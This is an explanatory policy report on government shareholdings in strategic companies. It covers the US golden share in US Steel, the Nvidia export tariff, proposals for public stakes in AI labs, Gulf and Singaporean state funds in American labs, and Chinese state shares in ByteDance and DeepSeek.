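The share also lets its holder appoint one director. It pays no dividends, and the government cannot sell or transfer it, according to press reports cited by the law firm Cravath. Nippon wanted it to expire after three or four years, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick insisted that it last forever.

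Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the charter gives these powers to Trump by name and passes them to the Treasury and Commerce departments when he leaves office. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the vetoes to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary. He appointed David Shapiro as the government's director. Shapiro was the department lawyer who had brought Intel its offer three months earlier.

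The administration used a veto within months. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, which employed 800 people. The government blocked the closure, and the company kept the plant open, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article.

That article also makes a good case that the share is legal. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets a government committee review foreign takeovers and set conditions on those that threaten national security. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a threat exists, and the companies agreed to the conditions. This power applies only when a foreign buyer needs approval, so the government could not have used it to get a golden share in Intel.

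### Nvidia: a share of sales without shares

In August 2025 Trump proposed taking part of Nvidia's revenue from selling AI chips to China. US law forbids taxes on exports and fees for export licences, so officials used an import tariff instead. World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China* describes how chips made in Taiwan first enter the US, where the government charges the 25% tariff, and then go on to China.

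Two measures in January 2026 put this into effect. Trump imposed the tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, but exempted chips meant for most uses inside the US. A day later, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for licences to sell such chips to China case by case, after previously refusing almost all of them. It also required a laboratory in the US to test the chips first, which gives Nvidia a reason to bring them into the country.

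Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out three possible objections:

- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. This tariff may not be meant to change imports at all, because it appears to fall mainly on chips that are only passing through.
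- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans fees "in connection with" licence applications. No court seems to have ruled on how far that ban reaches.
- The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Supreme Court has extended this to charges that directly burden exporting.

The government can reply that it collects the money on import and that chips made in the US would escape the tariff. Both points are formally correct, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips come to the US because of the testing rule. The first two objections seem strong, though a judge may never consider them. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it could win the case and then lose its licences. Two of its shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

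The income has been unreliable. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, which would bring in about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full sale price. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. China had restricted imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

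### What Congress has done

Congress has responded mainly with criticism, audits and proposed laws. Republican Senator Todd Young, who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, said in 2025 that the law was never meant to let the government take a large stake in Intel or any other major company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). In a review required by an earlier law, GAO recommended that the Commerce Department make plans for the research programmes Congress had ordered, and the department agreed. None of GAO's three recommendations concerns the shares.

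A House bill, H.R. 6875, would ban most licences for selling certain chips to China and a few other countries unless Congress approved each one by law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could decide whether officials may consider revenue or shares for the government when they rule on exports. If a court found the Nvidia tariff to be a tax on exports, Congress could not authorise it, because the Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports.

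### The case for taking shares

When the government funds research with a grant, the company's shareholders keep the profits if the research succeeds. A stake gives taxpayers a share of those profits. This matters most for start-ups, where a few successes have to cover the losses on many failures. Suppose the government gives ten start-ups $100 million each and takes 10% of every one. If nine fail and the tenth becomes worth $10 billion, the government's stake is worth $1 billion, as much as it spent on all ten.

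A grant without a stake would also have brought the government some return, through taxes on company profits. But a start-up may pay little tax for years while its shares rise, so the stake can add substantially to that return.

It is impossible to judge whether the public got a fair price for most of the research awards. To break even on the July round, the department would need the seven companies to be worth a combined $8.74 billion if it takes 10% of each, or $43.7 billion if it takes 2%.

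Supporters also argue, less convincingly, that government stakes give companies a reason to perform. Managers already profit from success through their own shares, and giving the government part of the company slightly reduces their portion. An investor with enough votes to replace managers can push them harder, but the Commerce Department describes its stakes as non-controlling.

Grants can reward performance more directly by paying only when a company reaches a milestone. GAO found that 11 companies in the factory programme had completed 24 milestones by April 2026, all before the contractual deadline. At Intel, shares replaced the milestones, and the department no longer asks for reports on progress toward them. Since April 2026, the department has also offered companies research money not tied to a specific project.

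Taking shares may have a better effect before the award, when a company that wants a large grant has an incentive to understate its future profits so that the project seems to need more help. If the company must give shares in return, a low forecast could also reduce the value placed on those shares and force it to hand over more of them. The Biden administration's claims on unexpectedly high profits, which covered 27 of 40 factory projects by July 2025, addressed the same problem without changing the companies' ownership.

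### The case against

Critics fear that government shareholders will run companies for political ends. The clearest example is Granite City, where keeping the steelworks open protected 800 jobs. US Steel must cover any losses, and the president bears none of them because his share has no economic rights. An owner entitled to 15% of the profits would at least bear 15% of the cost of a bad decision.

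The Harvard Law Review article defends the golden share as more flexible than the usual conditions on a takeover. A fixed ban on closing plants would apply even if steel demand collapsed, while a company can persuade the holder of a veto to allow a closure. That flexibility is an advantage, but it also means the company has to keep asking for permission, and an official can want something unrelated in return.

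The government does not need shares to direct a company. MP gave up its Chinese customers under a contract, and Nvidia needs licences to sell H200 chips to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve the sales, though Nvidia had also lobbied for them for months.

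There is more evidence that the deals favour some competitors over others. The government has invested in three rival magnet makers but has promised to buy from only one of them, MP. The Defense Department must buy all the magnets from MP's new plant, and Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, expected MP to be able to cover US defence needs for the foreseeable future. That could leave few military orders for the other two, Vulcan Elements and USA Rare Earth, which are now partly owned by the Commerce Department.

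Ordinary grants also favour their recipients, but asking for shares narrows the field further, because universities and nonprofits such as Natcast have no shares to give. The department had other reasons for cancelling Natcast's award, including a Justice Department opinion that the nonprofit's creation was illegal. Still, money meant for laboratories that many companies could use is now going to individual firms.

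Selling the stakes may be the hardest part. Shares in a private start-up such as Extropic have no ready market. MP's shares trade every day, but they fell from about $48 in November 2025 to $36 a year later (Earnings Feed's *MP*). A sale by the government, the largest shareholder, could push them down further, especially because investors might take it as a sign that government support was weakening. The government would also still owe MP the guaranteed price until the ten years were up. Waiting to sell is risky too. The Intel stake lost about $20 billion of its value between mid-July and late November 2026.

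## Proposals for the US public to own part of the AI labs

The US government gave grants, loans or permission in exchange for its interests in chip and mineral companies. In June and July 2026, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI each suggested that the public should also own part of the leading AI labs, but without paying for the shares. Sanders wants half of each company and a say in its decisions, OpenAI suggested 5%, and Trump did not name a figure. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026, and no lab appears to have given the government any shares.

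### How the idea spread

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas it called "early and exploratory". AI companies would help finance the fund. According to The Next Web (2026), it would invest in AI developers and in businesses that adopt the technology, and would pay the returns directly to citizens.

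Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his plan on 2 June. Three days later, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Trump also promised to meet the heads of the big AI developers, but had not done so by 17 June, when *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) described the idea as a very hard sell for most of the industry apart from OpenAI. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly.

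On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. OpenAI wanted other labs to give a similar stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in June that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration. But the company has supported related ideas. A policy paper it released that month mentions sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and "pre-distributive" capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders's bill lists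 Anthropic among the industry's supporters of an AI wealth fund. That is a fair description of its support for the general idea, but supporting a fund is different from offering it Anthropic's own shares.

Only Sanders has published a draft law. His bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June with no cosponsors, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no later action. Unless both chambers pass it, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The idea may outlast the bill, as Mueller reported in October that progressives were already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals, with an eye on the 2028 election (*Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, 2026).

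### Who would hold the shares

| | Trump administration | Sanders | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Not stated | 50% | 5% |
| How the public gets it | Companies give shares voluntarily | Companies pay a tax in new shares | OpenAI and other labs donate shares |
| Holder | Undecided | A Treasury fund run by seven commissioners | A public wealth fund or individual accounts |
| Votes | Not stated | Half of the votes in each class of shares | Not stated |
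| Who benefits | The American public, perhaps through household dividends | Residents, through payments and public services | Citizens, through direct payments |
| New law needed | Probably | Yes | Probably |

Trump's advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that the government helps fund, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Altman pictured a mix of the two, Semafor reported. Vice President JD Vance favours what he calls "pre-distribution" over yearly cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

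The choice between a single fund and personal accounts affects control as well as income. A company's directors would have to listen, at least occasionally, to a fund with 5% of the votes, but not to millions of children with a few dollars of stock each. However, a later government would find it harder to take money out of personal accounts than to redirect a fund. Trump Accounts would leave out most adults unless Congress changed the rules.

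Even a donation of shares would probably require a new law. The CHIPS Act gave the government an arguable basis for trading grants for Intel shares, but it offers no obvious way to accept shares from an AI lab as a gift. NOTUS's sources said the legal mechanism was unclear and might be an obstacle. If officials did find a way to accept the shares, the Constitution would still require Congress to approve any spending of the resulting income out of the Treasury.

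The government could buy the shares instead, but 5% of OpenAI would cost nearly five times as much as the Intel stake. None of the three proposals involves buying shares.

### How Sanders's bill would take half of each company

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would pay a tax in newly issued shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the government, giving it half the company. An investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%.

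The bill also taxes any shares a company issues later, including those it gives to employees, although Sanders calls the tax one-time. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion, half of it already in the fund, raises $100 billion by selling new shares. It must give the fund the same number of shares for free. The fund's half rises from $500 billion to $550 billion, while the earlier private shareholders' holdings fall from $500 billion to $450 billion, a loss of 50 cents for every dollar raised. AI labs raise money often, so over time this charge could matter nearly as much as the original tax.

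The bill would also cover companies well beyond the labs. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies covered are worth $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, would be only about 6% of the fund. Much of the rest would have to come from cloud companies and chipmakers, probably including Intel. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, and the tax would apply only to the AI part.

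Because the government would receive half of each class of shares, special voting shares would not protect founders. Anthropic, where the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, would presumably have to issue a second such share. With half of the votes, the government could block any proposal that needs a majority, but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. The fund would get only as many board seats as its shares entitle it to, which might be few at a company like OpenAI, whose nonprofit foundation appoints the board.

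Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the House speaker for three. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would draw up every list, though Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan. The bill's main protection against one-party control is that no more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

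The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. The directors they sent to company boards could put those goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

### What a 5% stake would be worth

At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Divided among about 341 million US residents, that is about $125 each. Residents could receive this amount only once, and only if the fund sold all its shares. If the fund instead paid out 5% of its value each year, each resident would get $6.25 annually.

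| Value of the company or companies | Value of 5% | Per resident | Yearly payment at 3% | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion (outdated OpenAI valuation) | $15 billion | $44 | $1.32 | $2.20 |
| $852 billion (OpenAI, March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $3.75 | $6.25 |
| $1 trillion (OpenAI's reported hope for its listing) | $50 billion | $147 | $4.40 | $7.33 |
| $2 trillion (hypothetical) | $100 billion | $293 | $8.80 | $14.66 |
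| $16 trillion (OpenAI and several large technology companies) | $800 billion | $2,346 | $70 | $117 |

Some reports, such as *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake* (Torres, 2026), put the stake at $15 billion because they use the $300 billion valuation. This understates its value by about 65%. The last row uses The Fulcrum's estimate, which assumes that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would also give 5%. Even then, each resident would receive only about $10 a month.

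The table assumes the fund can turn 5% of its value into cash every year. If the companies pay no dividends, it has to sell shares. A fund that sold 5% of its remaining shares each year would have about 60% of its original shares left after ten years. Its payments could still grow if share prices rose faster than its holdings shrank.

Sanders's much larger fund would have the same problem. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,026 per resident, which matches his promise of more than $1,000. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. The other shareholders would own as many shares as the fund and receive equal dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total.

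Sanders himself acknowledged that many AI companies are unprofitable. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he did not expect normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". A first payment of $1,000 therefore seems very unlikely, especially since Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing.

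### The comparison with Alaska

Both Altman and Sanders point to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state created 50 years ago to save part of its oil revenue. It has more than $89 billion in assets and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Alaska has roughly 740,000 people, so the fund holds about $120,000 per resident, nearly a thousand times what 5% of OpenAI would provide per American.

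Alaska also receives money instead of shares. Oil companies pay the state for oil it owns, and the fund invests the money widely, so it can do well even when the oil industry does badly. The value of a fund that kept its AI shares would depend on a few companies. OpenAI's April plan is closer to Alaska's model because it calls for diversified investments. But a fund that started with donated OpenAI shares would need to sell some of them to diversify.

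Alaska's experience also suggests that payments would be unpredictable. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. Each year the state legislature decides how much of the fund's earnings goes to residents and how much to public services, as Congress would have to do. The 2025 dividend came to less than 1% of the fund.

### Whether shares are a good way to spread the gains

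Supporters of public ownership worry that AI will shift income from workers to the owners of AI companies. Public shares in these companies would offer some insurance against this, because they would probably gain value if many people lost their jobs to AI. Recent polling suggests that most American workers support some kind of public AI fund or dividend, according to the Hoover Institution.

Sanders also makes a moral argument that the public should share in the wealth because AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. This is a better argument for paying something back than for this fund. Much of that work came from people outside the US, who would receive nothing, and an American who wrote ten books would get the same payment as one who wrote none.

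The government can also share in AI companies' gains by taxing them instead of owning part of them. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, objected to public ownership with the words "JUST. TAX. THEM." The 21% federal corporate tax already works like a claim on about a fifth of a company's profits, and Congress could raise it for AI companies.

Supporters can reply that the labs, like the chip start-ups, may pay little tax for years while their shares rise. This is a good reply for a fund willing to sell its shares, but it does not help Sanders much, because his fund would wait for dividends. It would receive money only once the companies had profits to distribute, and by then they would probably be paying tax too.

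Share prices could also collapse. Lichtenberg called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism would be fair if the government bought the shares, but a donation or a tax in shares gives the companies no cash. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, but if Congress had come to rely on the fund for health care or housing, a crash would force it to cut spending or find the money elsewhere. The bill bars the fund from rescuing AI companies, but the ban does not cover other federal money, and a government that owned half the industry would have a strong reason to use that money for a rescue.

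### Whether ownership would give the public a voice

Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI. His commissioners could, for example, try to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or replacing much of its customers' workforce. American Action Forum, which favours free markets, instead expects government ownership to bring political interference that slows innovation. It also doubts that directors with identical goals could sit on the boards of rival companies without coordinating them, although the bill forbids such coordination. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of government and corporations.

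Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* predicts nearly the opposite. A government that profits from AI companies might remove regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition to raise the value of its shares. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, similarly described a "built-in conflict of interest" (Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*).

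Which prediction is more plausible depends on the design. Sanders's commissioners would have votes and a legal duty to promote safety and worker welfare, so they could act against the fund's financial interest, although the payments to voters would make that unpopular. A 5% stake without votes would create the conflict of interest without giving the public a voice. OpenAI has not said whether its shares would carry votes, but 5% of the votes would rarely decide anything. Congress could also restrict AI companies through ordinary laws, as it does in industries where the government owns nothing. Sanders's best answer is that legislation is slow, while a director can object before the company acts.

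### Political favour and companies that refuse

The timing of OpenAI's offer made some investors suspicious. When the 5% figure became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, and OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to please the administration than a way to help the public.

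Altman has a reasonable defence, since he had been discussing the idea with officials for more than a year and, if every lab gave 5%, none would gain an advantage over the others. The donations could still help the industry as a whole. A 5% gift would cost OpenAI's shareholders a tenth of what Sanders's tax would, so it would be worth making if it lowered the chance of such a tax by more than about ten percentage points. Sanders's bill probably never had that good a chance of passing, so fear of it is unlikely to be the only motive. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called the 5% offer "tip money" and, like Sanders, wants the government to take half.

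A voluntary plan adds pressure on companies that would rather keep their shares. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, told Chalfant that when the Defense Department owns part of one bidder, rival companies expect to lose the contract. Intel's directors were warned that refusing would have consequences, and an AI lab that needs permission to release or export a model might expect the same without being told. Mueller speculated that the export controls the government imposed on Anthropic's newest models in June could become a step toward a stake. There is no evidence that officials imposed the controls for that reason, and the government lifted them within three weeks, with no reported transfer of shares.

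If the law required officials to award contracts and licences on their merits, the administration could more credibly answer that a company loses nothing by refusing. Sanders's bill avoids this problem by applying one mandatory rule to all companies, but the rule has a harsh threshold. A start-up whose yearly AI receipts grew from $199 million to $201 million would owe the government half of its shares.

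## Other countries' state funds as owners of AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all sold shares to funds owned by foreign governments. These funds hold small stakes, and their governments have no power to regulate the companies. China, France and Japan invest mostly in AI and chip companies at home, where the state can back up a small shareholding with laws, licences and subsidies.

### Gulf and Singaporean money in American labs

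Among the Gulf states, Abu Dhabi has invested most widely, mainly through MGX, an investment firm that the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched in 2024. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Semafor also reported that Qatar's state fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and that Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has invested in xAI.

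Two Singaporean state investors have invested in Anthropic. GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, led the lab's February 2026 funding round with the American firm Coatue, as GIC (2026) announced. GIC also co-led the May round, in which Temasek, a state-owned investment company, took part, according to Anthropic (2026).

| Fund | Government | Reported investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic (February, May and November 2026); OpenAI (six investments, including March 2026); xAI (January 2026) |
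| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic; xAI |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic (2025, February and May 2026) |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic (May 2026) |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI ($3 billion, February 2026) |

A funding round's total includes every investor's money, so it is a poor guide to what a state fund paid. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists four rounds that MGX joined between January and May 2026: $20 billion for xAI, $30 billion and $65 billion for Anthropic, and $122 billion for OpenAI. Shortly before Anthropic's February round, MGX was in talks to provide only hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026).

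MGX nevertheless had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic when the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, according to a spokesperson cited in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). The February investment of $900 million cannot explain this gain. Anthropic was worth $380 billion at the time, so its value would have had to rise to more than $8 trillion.

MGX must therefore have either bought much of its stake earlier or invested far more later. It held some Anthropic shares before February. In 2024 a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of Anthropic stock from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion. Those shares could have gained roughly $20 billion in value by now, but it is unclear whether MGX holds them.

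A $20 billion gain would equal about 2% of Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion. MGX's holding is worth more than the gain because it also includes what MGX paid, but it is probably still a low single-digit percentage of the company.

### How little the shares decide

The public announcements of these investments mention no board seats, board observers or vetoes for the state funds. An investor that leads a round, as GIC did, has usually helped negotiate the price and put in a large amount. Leading a round does not by itself give GIC any say in how Anthropic runs its business.

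At Anthropic, the funds probably hold voting shares. Anthropic says the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are "primarily strategic business partners", which does not describe a financial investor such as GIC well. But voting shares give the funds very little influence, because the co-founders can outvote everyone else and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. Suppose a fund owns 2% of the ordinary shares, and about 30% of all ordinary shares are non-voting. The other 70% carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund has about 1.4%.

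MGX is no better placed to control OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, so its former shareholders now own part of a much larger company that Elon Musk controls. A fund that wanted to influence xAI's models would have to persuade Musk while holding only a small stake in the merged company.

MGX's investments in three rival labs also suggest that it cares more about returns than about directing any one of them. If OpenAI takes customers from Anthropic, MGX loses on one holding and gains on the other. Owning all three stakes could give it a reason to discourage fierce price competition among the labs, but a shareholder without a board seat has few ways to do that.

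### How the US reviews foreign stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviewed the sale of US Steel, can examine any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A leading AI lab is probably one of these companies.

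A smaller stake in such a company falls under the committee's authority if it gives the investor any of the following:

- access to important technical information that the company does not publish
- a seat on the board, a place as an observer, or the right to nominate someone for either
- a part in important decisions about the sensitive technology or data, other than by voting shares

The committee generally cannot review a passive stake, which is one that carries neither control nor any of these rights. An investor with 10% of the votes or less does not count as having control if it holds the shares solely as a passive investment. A fund that owned 2% but privately planned to direct the company would not meet that condition, despite its small stake.

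If a Gulf fund buys 2% of a lab and receives only ordinary shares, the committee has no authority over the purchase. The committee can review the investment if the lab also lets the fund send an observer to board meetings. The distinction is sensible because an observer could learn how the lab trains its models or when it plans to release them.

Notifying the committee is usually voluntary, but a fund in which a foreign government owns at least 49% must give notice before it buys 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. A smaller investment may also require notice if it carries one of the listed rights and the company would need an export licence to send its technology to the investor. No public information suggests that any state fund is close to owning 25% of an American lab.

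Trump's investment policy of February 2025 welcomed passive investment from all countries and promised faster reviews for investors from allied ones. This gives a fund from Abu Dhabi or Singapore good reason to give up board rights, because a passive investor can share in a lab's profits without a long review.

The passive label depends only on the rights an investor receives with its shares. A lab might still listen to a passive investor because it hopes for more money later. The committee has no role when a lab merely rents a data centre in the Gulf, although the US government can control the export of the chips inside it.

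### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic turned down Saudi investment in 2024, citing national security. In July 2025, WIRED published parts of an internal message in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the message with Amodei's earlier view that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

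Amodei's main argument was about competition. He estimated that investors in the Middle East had at least $100 billion available, and thought that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. Anthropic's rivals were already building ties there. Musk and Sam Altman had joined Trump's tour of the region that May (Kurko 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*), and an Emirati state investor was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project.

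Amodei criticized this situation as a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by forming ever closer ties with Gulf governments. If the industry had agreed to refuse Gulf investment, no lab would have fallen behind. Without such an agreement, Anthropic would be at a disadvantage if it refused alone, because the governments would invest elsewhere.

He wanted to keep the investments "purely financial", so that they gave the funds no leverage. But he wrote that a government that might invest in the next round would have "some soft power", and that the largest investments might be hard to get without further concessions. This resembles the hold-up problem between the power plant and the coal mine, because a lab that has planned its spending around an investor's next payment will find it hard to refuse a request made just before the payment arrives.

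Criticism grew after MGX invested in 2026. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In a policy paper that May, the company had urged the US and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments without mentioning its shareholder in Abu Dhabi. The UAE bans political parties and scores 18 out of 100 on the Freedom House index of political freedom. The article also cites research and press reports linking Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, to surveillance of dissidents.

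Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake made Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere belief. This goes somewhat too far, because a company can accept a passive investor's money and still sincerely want to deny that investor advanced chips. The Intercept considers MGX's influence over Anthropic probably limited.

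The moral objection is stronger. Amodei conceded that the investment would enrich dictators, and wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit. MGX's $20 billion gain shows how large that benefit can be, and Abu Dhabi can spend the money on anything, including surveillance.

Anthropic could also use the competitive argument, that it may take Gulf money because its rivals do, to justify building data centres in the Gulf or giving investors more rights. Amodei's distinction between financial and other investments is a reasonable limit, but it depends on Anthropic continuing to turn down better terms from investors who want more than a financial stake.

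Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 has probably reduced the soft power that Amodei feared. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the company and its shareholders were selling, so no single state fund was essential. But the listing also made it much harder to keep a government out, because anyone can now buy Anthropic's voting shares on the Nasdaq. MGX had already bought more shares in the offering.

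### China's chip fund and its 1% shareholdings

China's government has financed its chip industry since 2014 through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund. The finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies have committed about 690 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion, in three phases, most recently in 2024. The fund buys ordinary minority stakes in companies such as SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and its representatives have sat on SMIC's board. Its main purpose is to build an industry that can do without foreign suppliers.

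A special management share gives the state a say in a company for much less money. In April 2021 a state-owned company paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The price was based on the unit's registered capital, which had just been increased to 200 million yuan, and not on the value of ByteDance's business.

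Yang and Goh (2021) reported that three state entities owned the buyer, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. The government also got a board seat, which an ordinary shareholder with 1% of the votes would not have. The seat went to an official named Wu Shugang. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Financial Times report that Wu has a say over business strategy.

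The government bought into this unit because of its licences. According to a ByteDance statement quoted by the South China Morning Post, the unit holds some of the licences that the company's Chinese video and information platforms need. These platforms include Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao. The state gained a say in the Chinese business by acquiring rights in this subsidiary, without buying into ByteDance's parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands and has many foreign shareholders.

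A similar deal at Weibo, a Chinese social network, gave the state clearer powers. The state investor bought 1% of a subsidiary and received one of its three board seats and a veto over certain matters, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management*. Without the veto, the other two directors could outvote the state's representative. Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate ownership data, writes that such shares can also bring control over content and major investment decisions. These rights vary by company, so Weibo's terms do not prove that Wu has a veto at ByteDance.

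The Chinese government can already order an internet company to remove a video or take away its licence. Having a director on the board also lets it learn about a new product before launch and object in a private meeting, which is quicker and less visible than a public order. Other directors who expect an objection may also drop an idea before it comes to a vote.

ByteDance is also one of China's leading AI developers, best known for its Doubao chatbot. But the state's shares are in a unit that handles video and information platforms, so it is unclear whether Wu has any formal role in decisions about the company's AI models.

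### State investors in DeepSeek

State investors provided only 2% of the first funding round of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab known for powerful models that anyone can download. In the second round, in October 2026, they provided about 27% of 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Their share was roughly 28.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion). The internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and CATL's chairman together contributed 20 billion yuan.

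The 27% is a share of the money raised in the round, not of DeepSeek itself. If the round's investors received 10% of the company, for example, the state investors would own 2.7%. The figure also depends on which companies count as state investors. SMIC, which also took part in the round, has the Big Fund as a shareholder.

The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in DeepSeek's funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found two state-controlled telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, in the registration records. They are listed with private investors as members of a single partnership that DeepSeek uses for the round. The manager of such a partnership usually votes its shares, so the members may have no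 direct vote at DeepSeek.

DeepSeek has not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any state investor received a board seat or a veto. The two telephone companies may matter more as suppliers, since both operate large data centres.

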